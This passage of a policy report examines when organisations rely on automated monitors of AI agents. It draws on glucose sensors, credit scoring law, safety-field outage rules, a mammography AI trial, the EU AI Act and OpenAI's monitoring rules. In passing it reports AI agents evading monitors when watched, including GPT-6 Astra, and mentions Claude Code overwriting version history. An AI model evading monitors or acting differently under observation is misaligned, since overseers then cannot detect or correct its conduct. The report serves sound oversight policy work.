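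Results were worse than average at dangerously low glucose levels (40 to 60 mg/dL), where errors could do the most harm. In that range, 89% of readings in adults were within 15 mg/dL of the true value, but only 54% were in children. Fingerstick meters typically achieve 95% or better across the whole range of glucose levels.

Dexcom did not run a large trial of people treating themselves by the sensor alone. Mullally said in a presentation that the value of such a trial was unclear and that alternatives deserved consideration. Dexcom instead used its accuracy data in two computer simulations, one of 50,000 virtual patients over a single meal and the other of virtual patients over two weeks of treatment. Dexcom (2016) reported that dosing by the sensor did not raise the risk under most conditions. The risk rose when users set the low-glucose alert too low, overreacted to trends or calibrated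 the sensor less than once a day. Mullally added that the reduction in time at low glucose levels depended on alerts that users could choose not to set.

Dexcom also tested how people would use the device. Some participants said that if they woke with symptoms of low blood sugar, they would trust the sensor over the symptoms and go back to sleep. Training reduced some of the risks, but the tests did not establish how people would use trend information in daily life.

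In July 2016, an FDA advisory panel considered this evidence and experience with the device on the market. Most members found it adequate as a whole, according to the FDA's *Brief Summary of the Clinical Chemistry and Clinical Toxicology Devices Panel Meeting* (2016). They voted 8–2 that the device was safe for the new use, 9–1 that it was effective and 8–2 that its benefits outweighed its risks. The medical news site Healio (2016) reported that David Cooke, who voted against the device on safety, told the panel that modelling and anecdotal experience were "not reassuring enough without clinical trial data". Dexcom (2016) announced the FDA's approval on 20 December, which applied to people aged two and over, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Expands Indication for Continuous Glucose Monitoring System*.

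Healio (2016) quoted researchers who said that some users already trusted their sensors enough to base treatment on them, and that Dexcom could not train these users because training would have promoted an unapproved use. Under the switch-off test, these users were already relying on the sensor. Dexcom had a commercial interest in making this argument, since it hoped the new label would make the device eligible for insurance coverage for older patients. But the problem was real, because a rule that only forbids reliance can leave people relying on a device without instructions for doing so safely.

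After approval, users still had to do fingersticks, though less often. Dexcom's plans required one every 12 hours to calibrate the sensor. Users also had to test in situations where the sensor was known to be less trustworthy: when the device showed no reading or no trend arrow, when their symptoms did not match its reading, and when they had taken acetaminophen (paracetamol).

The FDA later turned its judgement into numerical requirements. *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) codified requirements that had applied since 2018 to a class of glucose sensors that can share data with other devices. For readings below 70 mg/dL in adults, for example, manufacturers must show that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. The lower limit of a 95% confidence interval must exceed 85%, so a good average from a small study is not enough.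 Manufacturers must also publish in the labelling the rate of missed alerts, which corresponds to an AI monitor's miss rate.

The FDA also has a product category for glucose sensors that can replace fingersticks while the user controls treatment, but are not meant to control automated insulin dosing. A user who sees an implausible reading can test again before acting, while an automated pump might act on it at once. The same difference is a reason to ask for stronger evidence about a monitor that approves an agent's actions on its own than about one that advises a reviewer.

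The comparison has limits. Dexcom could check a sensor reading against a blood sample taken at the same time, and its adult study produced 2,263 of these paired measurements from only 50 people. Nobody has an equally quick and authoritative way to measure whether an agent's session was bad. An AI agent may also change its behaviour to avoid the monitor, a problem glucose sensors don't have.

### When a score becomes a decision

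European data protection law treats reliance as a matter of how much influence an automated output has. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions come with safeguards such as the right to human intervention.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the scope of this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that its clients made the lending decisions.

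The CJEU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refused loans in almost all cases where the consumer's score was too low. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), states that scoring falls under the GDPR's prohibition in so far as clients give it a determining role. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether an exception applied.

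The Court reasoned partly that if the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, and the bank generally could not because it lacked the information. A similar gap could arise when a business uses a monitor supplied by an AI developer. The developer could say that its customers decide what to review, while the customers know nothing about the monitor's misses. Someone has to be responsible for showing that the monitor is good enough for how the customers use it.

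The ruling does not make every AI monitor subject to Article 22. A monitor that reviews an agent's code changes usually doesn't decide anything about a person, although one that led a company to suspend a customer's account might. The Court also set no percentage threshold for when a client draws strongly on a score. But its reasoning closely fits the third use. If staff open none of the 99,000 sessions that a monitor leaves unflagged, the absence of a flag determines the outcome of each one, even though people decide what happens to the other 1,000.

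The FDA decided what a manufacturer could claim about its device and wanted evidence before it allowed a stronger claim. The CJEU instead looked at what banks did with a score, whatever the agency called it. The switch-off test follows the CJEU in looking at practice, because an organisation may change how it uses a monitor without changing how it describes it. The FDA's approach is more useful for the next step, deciding what evidence would justify the reliance.

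### Hard cases

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment its main defence against misbehaviour by the model and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". This could describe the first use, in which the monitor only adds alerts. OpenAI is also open about Astra's ability to evade monitors, which suggests that it does not want to rely on them too much.

Inside OpenAI, however, the monitor probably does more than add alerts. Under the company's new procedures, staff should pause work when nobody can respond quickly enough to a severe alert. If work has to stop when the alert system isn't working properly, the company relies on that system. The case is less clear for outside customers. Monitoring them takes significant computing power, but a company might also pay for that just to get useful extra alerts. The answer depends on whether OpenAI would have released Astra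 with the same access and no monitoring, which OpenAI doesn't say in its overview.

Human approval can also hide reliance, because the approval rate doesn't show how well the person checked. Suppose a monitor recommends allowing 1,000 actions, 30 of which are bad, and a person approves 970. The person may have refused exactly the 30 bad actions, or refused 30 at random and probably stopped only about one of the bad actions. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, similarly notes that almost no overrides could mean that the system is excellent or that people trust it too much.

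The time each approval takes is more informative. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each action, 1,000 approvals take less than six hours. If each would take ten minutes without the monitor's recommendation, the same work would take about 167 hours. The organisation is relying on the monitor in place of the other 161 hours or so of review, even though a person has approved every action. Another sign, according to DLA Piper, is that a reviewer has to give more justification for disagreeing with the system than for agreeing, in which case the recommendation can become the real decision.

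An organisation with more than one monitor should apply the test to all of them together, and ask what people would have to do if none were running. If it tested two monitors separately, it might find that it could switch off either one without changing anything, because the other would still be running. It could nonetheless be relying entirely on the pair.

Testing each monitor separately is still useful when the organisation makes claims about the monitors' combined performance. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad sessions and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If the same misleading message causes both to miss the same sessions, the combined miss rate could be as high as 10%. An organisation that claims a 1% miss rate therefore relies on each monitor and on the independence of their errors. If the second monitor only reviews sessions the first has flagged, it cannot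 catch any that the first missed.

A regulator can use labelling to keep a second device in a supporting role. The US regulation *21 C.F.R. § 862.1350* covers secondary alarms, which help users notice a warning from a glucose monitor. Their labels must state "Dosing decisions should not be made based on this device" and refer users to the instructions for the main system. An AI developer could give a similar instruction about an extra monitor, though the glucose-sensor case suggests that the developer should also check whether staff follow it.

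### Records that would show reliance

An outsider cannot switch off a company's monitor to see what happens, but ordinary records can answer most of the question.

| Record | Sign of reliance |
|---|---|
| Review procedures and staff hours before and after the monitor's introduction | Checks ended or shrank when the monitor arrived |
| A log of which sessions people opened and why | People open sessions only when the monitor flags them |
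| Permission settings and their history | Actions that once needed a person's approval now need only the monitor's |
| Time spent on each approval, with refusals and reasons | Reviewers have too little time to reach a judgement of their own |
| Safety cases and release decisions | The conclusion depends on the monitor's detecting misconduct |
| Incident logs from periods when the monitor was not working | Staff stopped agents, restricted them or added manual checks |

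Outage records are especially useful because an outage is close to a real switch-off test. If staff paused the agents whenever the monitor failed, they evidently thought the work was unsafe without it. If they carried on as usual, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have had enough other checks or may not have noticed that the monitor was down. The log of opened sessions would help show which.

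Organisations could collect much of this routinely. The checklist DLA Piper discusses already covers decision logs, override rates, reaction times and reviews of samples. For AI monitors, the most important addition would be a record of why someone opened each session. Without it, a company may be able to show that its staff reviewed thousands of sessions, but not whether they ever looked at one the monitor had passed.

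## What do other safety fields require while an automatic monitor is unproven?

Regulators of drinking water, buildings and nuclear plants have detailed rules about what people must do by hand when they cannot rely on an automatic monitor. Most of these rules cover a proven monitor that has broken down, so the manual checks can stop once it is repaired. An AI monitor may be running normally and still have an unknown miss rate. In that case, manual checks are needed until there is evidence that the monitor is reliable, and nobody can say in advance how long that evidence will take to collect.

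US drinking-water rules make manual sampling the default for measuring turbidity, or how cloudy the water is. Under *§ 141.74 Analytical and monitoring requirements* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a supplier that filters surface water must measure turbidity in samples of the filtered water at least every four hours. It may replace these samples with a continuous meter only if it regularly validates the meter's accuracy under a protocol that the state has approved.

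eCFR's *§ 141.174 Filtration sampling requirements* reverses this for individual filters at plants that use conventional or direct filtration. These plants must run a continuous meter on every filter, and hand samples are only a stopgap for when a meter fails.

### When a proven monitor breaks down

The turbidity meters on individual filters record a result every 15 minutes. If one fails, staff must take a sample every four hours, for no more than five working days. This gives them six readings a day instead of 96, which may be why the rule sets such a short limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gave systems serving fewer than 10,000 people longer, with 14 days to get the meter working again before they were in violation, and FindLaw's *What happens if my system's turbidity monitoring equipment fails?* showed the same text in January 2025.

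The same four-hour interval and five-day limit apply when a supplier's continuous disinfectant monitor fails. Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer may take one to four samples a day, depending on their size, instead of using a continuous monitor. But if the disinfectant falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre, they must sample every four hours until it recovers. A small organisation running AI agents could similarly read a few sessions a day and read many more as soon as it finds a bad one.

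Health Facilities Management's *Defining a fire watch for NFPA compliance* explains that the 2012 Life Safety Code of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) applies when a required fire alarm is out of service for more than four hours in a 24-hour period. The building's operator must then notify the responsible authority and either evacuate the building or provide an approved fire watch. In a fire watch, qualified people patrol the building for hazards and early signs of fire, and raise the alarm themselves.

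The four hours are cumulative. The Joint Commission's *Notification/Fire Watch*, guidance from a body that accredits US hospitals, illustrates this with sprinklers, for which the limit is ten hours. A hospital that turns its sprinklers off for eight hours and later for another three has passed the limit. A similar rule for AI monitors would prevent an organisation from ignoring a monitor that fails for 20 minutes fifteen times a day.

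States add details about how to run the watch. The Minnesota Department of Public Safety expects patrollers to reach every affected part of the building at least every 30 minutes, and they may have no other duties. According to the Nebraska State Fire Marshal's *Official Interpretation* (2007), the watch or evacuation must continue until the system works again. Minnesota also requires earlier notice than the NFPA does. The Minnesota Department of Health cites a state fire code that requires operators to tell the local fire official immediately about an outage of any length.

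The ban on other duties is worth copying. Engineers who are asked to read agent sessions whenever they have time will probably read the least when they are busiest, which may also be when the agents are doing the most.

Nuclear plants have to shut down if manual sampling goes on too long. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets operating conditions for each plant, including for its leak detectors. One detector measures radioactivity in the air around the reactor, which can reveal a leak in the cooling system. The NRC's *RCS Leakage Detection Instrumentation* covers Unit 2 of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. If the radioactivity monitor there stops working, staff must analyse an air sample every 12 hours and repair the monitor within 30 days. If they miss either deadline, they must shut the reactor down in two stages, the first within 12 hours and the second within 36. The NRC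 gives another plant the same 30 days for repairs but only six hours to reach the first stage of shutdown.

Brunswick's operators must also shut the reactor down if all the required leak detection systems fail at once. Air samples can replace one detector only while another is still working. By the same logic, if an organisation's only AI monitor fails, it should perhaps pause its riskiest agents rather than rely on a person who reads occasional sessions.

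A monitor can also be switched on without working properly. The NRC (2009) sought public comment on revised "operability requirements" for leak detection at one common type of reactor. Such requirements define when a plant may count the equipment as working. An organisation with AI monitors needs a similar definition. For example, if a logging fault means that a monitor receives only an agent's actions and not the reasoning it normally reads, it might still produce flags and appear to be working on a dashboard.

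These precedents give a fairly clear model for outages. The organisation decides beforehand how long a gap it can accept, what people will do by hand, and what it will stop if the repair takes too long. The acceptable gap may be shorter for AI agents than for a fire alarm, because so much can happen in that time. At 100,000 sessions a month, the invented organisation runs about 560 sessions in four hours.

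This model is harder to apply to a monitor that has never been proven. A limit of five or 30 days makes sense when a technician can order a spare part, but an organisation may need months to estimate its monitor's miss rate. If a rule required manual checks for only 30 days, the organisation would then be relying on the monitor without knowing whether it works.

### When people only partly trust the monitor

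Some water rules require suppliers to prove a method before they depend on it and to keep checking it afterwards. Operators must calibrate a continuous chlorine meter against a hand sample at least every five days, unless the state has approved another protocol. This is far less work than taking a hand sample every four hours, but it continues indefinitely.

Another provision lets laboratories use a cheaper nutrient broth to test for coliform bacteria, which can indicate contamination. They must first run at least 25 parallel tests on the water they normally test and show that the cheaper broth's false-positive and false-negative rates are below 10%. An organisation would want something close to this for an AI monitor, with people and the monitor independently judging the same sessions for a while. But 25 tests are too few to establish much. Even if all 25 samples were contaminated and the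 cheaper broth missed none of them, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. With fewer contaminated samples, the miss rate would be even less certain.

In cervical screening, laboratory staff examine cells from a smear test under a microscope for signs of cancer or earlier abnormalities. US rules require a second person to review at least 10% of the cases that the first reader judged negative. This reviewer must be a supervisor or a suitably experienced technologist, and must look at every slide from each selected case.

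The rule is a check on human readers rather than a machine, but AI monitors raise the same problem. People naturally re-examine abnormal slides but usually not negative ones. An organisation that reads only its flagged sessions is like a laboratory that double-checks only its abnormal slides.

A 10% review is better for estimating how many abnormal cases the first readers miss than for finding them all. Suppose a laboratory judges 10,000 cases negative and is wrong about 20 of them. The review will include about two of those 20, so about 18 will still be missed even if the reviewers make no mistakes. The invented organisation would have to read 9,900 of its 99,000 unflagged sessions to meet the same standard. At ten minutes each, this would take about ten full-time staff, and their sample would include about five of the 50 hidden bad sessions in the earlier example.

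The reviewers also miss errors. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a public comment to US health officials, Gill (2012) objects that rescreening looks for human errors with the same process that produced them, so "the worse the rescreening, the better the screening appears to be." If the reviewers in the example catch only half of the errors in the slides they recheck, they will find about one, and the laboratory will estimate that it has ten errors when it has 20. Gill adds that laboratories have little incentive to rescreen well, since they would rather believe that finding few errors means the screening is good.

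US rules partly address this by requiring laboratories to compare smear results with tissue samples and to look back at earlier negative cases. After an incident, an organisation with AI agents could similarly reread the sessions from the same agent that its monitor had passed. This would check sessions where there was reason to expect misses, but it would not give an overall miss rate.

Automation later took over part of this work. The FDA approved a slide-reading device called AutoPap in September 1995, according to BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Cervical Cancer Screening Technologies With Pap and HPV*. In CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a doctor says that laboratories struggled to decide how slides read with the new equipment should count toward the limit on how many a person may examine in a day, and that nobody yet knew what this meant for accuracy.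 An AI monitor that picks out passages for a reviewer raises a similar question, because the reviewer can get through more sessions in a day but may review each one less thoroughly.

In mental health hospitals in England, the dispute is about whether cameras should take over any of nurses' work. Some systems use an infrared camera in a patient's room to measure pulse and breathing, and can show staff short video clips. The *Brief guide* from the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health care in England, reports that such technology has been widely used since at least 2018. NHS England published its *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* about seven years later, in 2025. A systematic review that NHS England had requested found that the evidence did not support using surveillance technologies on these wards to improve safety or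 quality of care, or to reduce costs.

The NHS trust RDaSH has a policy that describes direct, in-person observation as the standard practice, which video may support but not replace. Staff who follow this policy would make the same visits without the cameras, so under the switch-off test they are not relying on the cameras.

Another trust lets the camera replace a visit for some readings. Oxford Health's *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room* tells patients that staff can view a 15-second video to take their pulse and breathing rate or to respond to an alert, but must go to the room if they cannot get the information in that time. This is reasonable where staff can tell that the camera has failed to produce a reading. It would not protect a patient if the camera produced a wrong reading that looked normal. Most AI monitors have the same weakness, because a harmful session that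 they miss looks just like a harmless one.

Monitoring can itself do harm. Some patients on the wards regard the cameras as unjustified surveillance, and CQC's *Vision based monitoring systems* says that hospitals should not use them for surveillance. Manual checks on AI agents raise a similar problem when sessions contain private conversations, so a rule that requires more human reading should also limit who may read what.

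### How a trial reduced double reading in breast screening

Breast screening is the best example of a field that tested an AI system before cutting back on human checks. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, which is expensive and hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce the number of second readings.

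In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a trial in which software randomly assigned each woman's examination to one of two groups after the images had been taken. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

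As a safeguard, the researchers had a radiologist read every examination, whatever its AI score. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. If the AI system failed to produce a score, as happened for 0.8% of women in the AI group, the examination received the standard reading. The researchers also tracked the share of women called back for more tests, since a fall could mean that radiologists were missing cancers.

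A planned safety analysis came late, about 17 months into the trial, after about 80,000 women had enrolled. The researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with an expected five under double reading. This limit was lenient, because detection could have fallen by almost 40% without reaching it. The analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but there was no sign that fewer readings had reduced detection.

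The full trial included 105,915 women after exclusions. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found, or 100% minus the miss rate.

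| Result | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

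In the AI group, radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings and screening found 29% more cancers. The false positive rate was almost the same in both groups.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval cancer result as a 12% reduction. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the reduction could easily be due to chance, and the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also calls it nonsignificant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly did. A 20% increase would have meant about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

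The extra detections are also hard to interpret, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers may otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some may never have harmed the patient. Lång and colleagues raised the second possibility after the safety analysis found more "in situ" cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In the full trial, Hernström and colleagues found that about half of the increase in these cancers was high-grade, so harmless detections are less likely to explain the whole increase.

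Ranking cases by AI score helps to find cancers, but leaving the low-scored cases unread can be dangerous. In the safety analysis, 208 of the AI group's 244 detected cancers were among the 7% of women with a score of 10. Radiologists found only six among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. That count includes only the cancers that a radiologist noticed, so it does not show that those examinations can go unread. In earlier studies of the same AI version, only 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, were in examinations with a score of 10. An organisation that judged its AI monitor only by the bad sessions its staff had already found could wrongly conclude that low-scored sessions need no human check.

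MASAI therefore supports reducing human reading, but not eliminating it. Women in the AI group still received an average of 1.15 readings each, compared with 2.07 in the control group. ecancer quotes Gommers as saying that the results do not support replacing health professionals and that the method still requires at least one radiologist. In the invented organisation, no human reads the 99,000 sessions that the monitor does not flag, so the organisation has already cut human reading further than the trial did.

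The evidence also took nearly five years to arrive, from the start of enrolment in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026. Those results apply to version 1.7.0 of one AI system, used with one type of mammography machine by mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre. Lång and colleagues expected developers to keep updating such systems, so they planned to store the trial's images to test new versions on cases with known outcomes. They also called for continued monitoring of any system in use, and warned that evidence of safety could make radiologists rely too much on AI over time.

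Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, although some questions remain unanswered. This seems defensible, since the trial compared entire screening procedures and found no sign of harm from the one with fewer readings. Few organisations that use AI monitors can cite a comparable test.

### The precedents side by side

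| Precedent | What triggers manual work | What people do, and how often | Time limit | What ends or reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proven monitor out of service* | | | | |
| Turbidity meter on a water filter | The meter fails | Test a sample every four hours | Five working days, or 14 days for smaller systems | The meter works again |
| Disinfectant monitor | The monitor fails | Test a sample every four hours | Five working days | The monitor works again |
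| Fire alarm | More than four hours out of service in 24 | Patrol at least every 30 minutes (Minnesota), or evacuate | None; the watch continues until repair | The alarm works again |
| Radioactivity monitor (Brunswick Unit 2) | The monitor stops working | Analyse an air sample every 12 hours | 30 days, then shutdown | The monitor works again |
| *Monitor or reader unproven, or only partly trusted* | | | | |
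| Turbidity meter for filtered water | The supplier has not validated a meter | Test a sample every four hours | None | Regular validation under a state-approved protocol |
| Negative cervical smears | A reader judges a case negative | A second person reviews at least 10% of cases | None | A standing duty |
| Cameras on mental health wards (RDaSH) | Staff use the cameras | Observe patients in person | None | In-person observation remains the standard |
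| Mammograms in MASAI | Every examination | One radiologist reads scores of 1 to 9, and two read a score of 10 | None | A trial tested the removal of second readings |

The table shows no deadline for any monitor or reader that people only partly trust. Both the filtered-water meter and the MASAI trial allow for fewer manual checks, depending on evidence. The FDA likewise required evidence before users of glucose sensors could give up most fingerstick tests.

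### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Most of these monitors measure something that experts have already defined. The water rules, for example, list approved methods for measuring turbidity and state the units. There is no such standard for judging an AI session. When a user asked Claude Code to "clean up the PR" and it overwrote the version history, the harm depended on what the user had meant. Two careful reviewers could disagree about such a session without either having made a mistake.

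The other fields also have a manual way to settle whether the monitor was right. Water staff can take a sample from the same pipe and test it within hours. In MASAI, tissue samples confirmed which women had cancer, and the two-year follow-up showed that radiologists had missed about a quarter of cancers even when two of them read each scan. Without the follow-up, double reading would have looked much more accurate than it was.

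An organisation with AI agents could match MASAI's sample size in about a month, but a person who reads a session may overlook what the monitor missed, and a missed bad session may never be discovered. The comparison works better for misconduct that someone can verify outside the transcript, such as an airline's AI agent falsely claiming to have issued a refund. Organisations could first measure a monitor's miss rate on such cases, as long as they do not assume that the result holds for vaguer kinds of misconduct.

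Occasional samples also reveal less about agents than about water. Water leaving a filter at noon is likely to resemble the water that left at eleven, so one sample gives some evidence about the hours around it. Agent sessions are separate pieces of work, often with different users and tools. If the invented organisation read one session every four hours, a good result would be very weak evidence about the roughly 560 others in that period. An interim rule for AI agents should therefore set the number or share of sessions that people read, as well as how often they read them.

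Manual substitutes in the other fields also take little enough work to keep up for a while. A water plant needs six samples a day, and a few people can patrol a building. The invented organisation would need more than a hundred full-time staff to read every session, so it will usually have to read only a sample and restrict what agents may do. A nuclear plant similarly combines air samples with a deadline for shutdown.

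Finally, an upcoming check does not affect how clear water is or how visible a tumour is. Patients may behave differently when they know a camera is in the room, but the pulse and breathing rate it measures are hard to fake. An AI agent, however, may be able to change what it writes or does when it has signs that someone is watching, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to avoid detection. Manual checks should therefore give the agent as little warning as possible, which favours choosing sessions at random after they have finished over inspecting them at set times. A monitor's validation results can also stop applying when the agent changes, whereas a meter that passed a validation test last month is probably still accurate today.

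## What do AI laws and company rules require today?

AI rules require less manual checking than the rules for water plants or cervical screening. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain systems, and OpenAI expects its staff to act quickly when a monitor flags a serious problem. Neither specifies how many unflagged sessions people must read, or how low a monitor's miss rate must be before they may read fewer. OpenAI comes closest to a rule for unproven monitors, because it has a second AI model review a random 5% of the activity that its first monitor clears. However, this sampling doesn't by itself put any of that activity in front of a person.

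### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Many of the AI Act's most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that a system can be classed as high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or because its use is on a list of sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

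For these systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that develops the system (the provider) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny.

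These provisions give overseers knowledge and powers, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of cases that people must examine and no test that a monitor must pass. A company could give a reviewer training, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and still show the reviewer only the sessions that the monitor flagged. A regulator might object that someone who sees only flagged sessions cannot "duly monitor" the system, in Article 14's words. The company could reply that its monitor makes the oversight proportionate, and the wording does not clearly settle the matter.

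Article 14 does impose one firm manual check, on systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer, the organisation using the system, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule applies however accurate the system is. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

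However, the two people examine only matches. If a system scans 10,000 faces and reports 20 matches, they check those 20, and nobody has to check the other 9,980 for missed matches. The rule protects people from the consequences of a false match, presumably as intended, but following it would not reveal the system's miss rate.

Deployers have their own duty under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which Laux and Ruschemeier summarise as assigning oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, had postponed these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

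Article 14 does not mention AI monitors, so whether it covers one depends on its general wording. A software company's coding agents and the monitor that watches them are probably not high-risk. Agents that mark school exams may well be, and their provider could present a monitor as one of its oversight measures. The monitor could hardly be the only measure, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons". A monitor could also be high-risk itself if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. The people who read its flags would then need to be aware of automation bias, and arguably so would anyone who assumed a session was harmless because the monitor had not flagged it.

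### Why awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the article places the duty on the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls many other likely causes, including workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as just handing over a notice. They argue that the law should require measures that make the bias less likely.

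A regulator can easily check whether a provider supplied a notice, but not whether the notice worked. Proving that automation bias influenced a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this will often be difficult or impossible. One wrong approval doesn't prove bias, because careful reviewers make mistakes too.

If reviewers caught 80 of 100 known bad sessions without seeing the monitor's verdict, but only 55 of 100 similar sessions when they knew the monitor had passed them, that would be good evidence of automation bias. But an investigator would need 200 sessions already known to be bad and a deployer willing to run the comparison. An organisation that has never looked for bad sessions its monitor missed is unlikely to have those 200 sessions.

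A provider might also add so many warnings that reviewers become too wary and reject correct outputs, and the deployer would bear much of the loss. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that such overcorrection may fit the purpose of Article 14 better than too little correction, if lawmakers were willing to accept some human error to let humans make the decisions. With AI agents, the losses would include harmless work that reviewers stop and the time they spend investigating it.

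Laux and Ruschemeier want future harmonised standards, technical specifications that help companies comply with the Act, to refer to current research on automation bias. They also want them to hold both providers and deployers accountable. The relevant standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still under development in December 2025, according to a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025).

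Under the guide, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more demanding the verification and governance it needs, other things being equal. AESIA also accepts that human intervention in every decision is often impossible or undesirable. A standard could turn the guide's principle into an interim rule by setting a minimum sample of unflagged cases for people to check when a system's monitors have no measured miss rate.

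### Guidance for banks in Singapore

The AI risk management guidelines of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, also urge financial institutions to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB, describes these guidelines and MAS's Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework, which gives more detailed guidance on how to authorise agents' actions, record them and escalate them for human review.

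Pan argues that a person should perhaps judge a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient, but may not need to check an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions. This is a reasonable way to ration staff time. But a bank that reviews only the actions it considers risky will not learn how often its agents go wrong on the rest, so it cannot judge whether it classified the risks correctly. Reviewing a small random sample of the actions it considers low-risk would help.

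Banks have a strong financial reason to cut human review. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. At that share, halving oversight would cut variable costs by 35–37.5% if nothing else changed. Pan says there is no single formula for assessing whether a human checkpoint works, and he wants the industry to gather evidence on where people catch material problems. Until banks have that evidence, they can estimate the savings from removing a check but not how many problems would go undetected.

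### OpenAI's rule for monitoring and pausing

OpenAI's rule of August 2026 is much more specific. It requires monitoring for all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, if they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had focused mainly on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and it did not cover the evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, after concluding that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

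The monitoring has several stages. Detectors read the model's activations at every token (a small unit of text) and pass possible problems to more expensive automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and its full activity history. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can determine conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the system first detects the activity.

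OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it, although the figure varies substantially between workloads. At that rate, monitoring $10 million of computing would cost about $2 million, not including pay for the people who answer the alerts.

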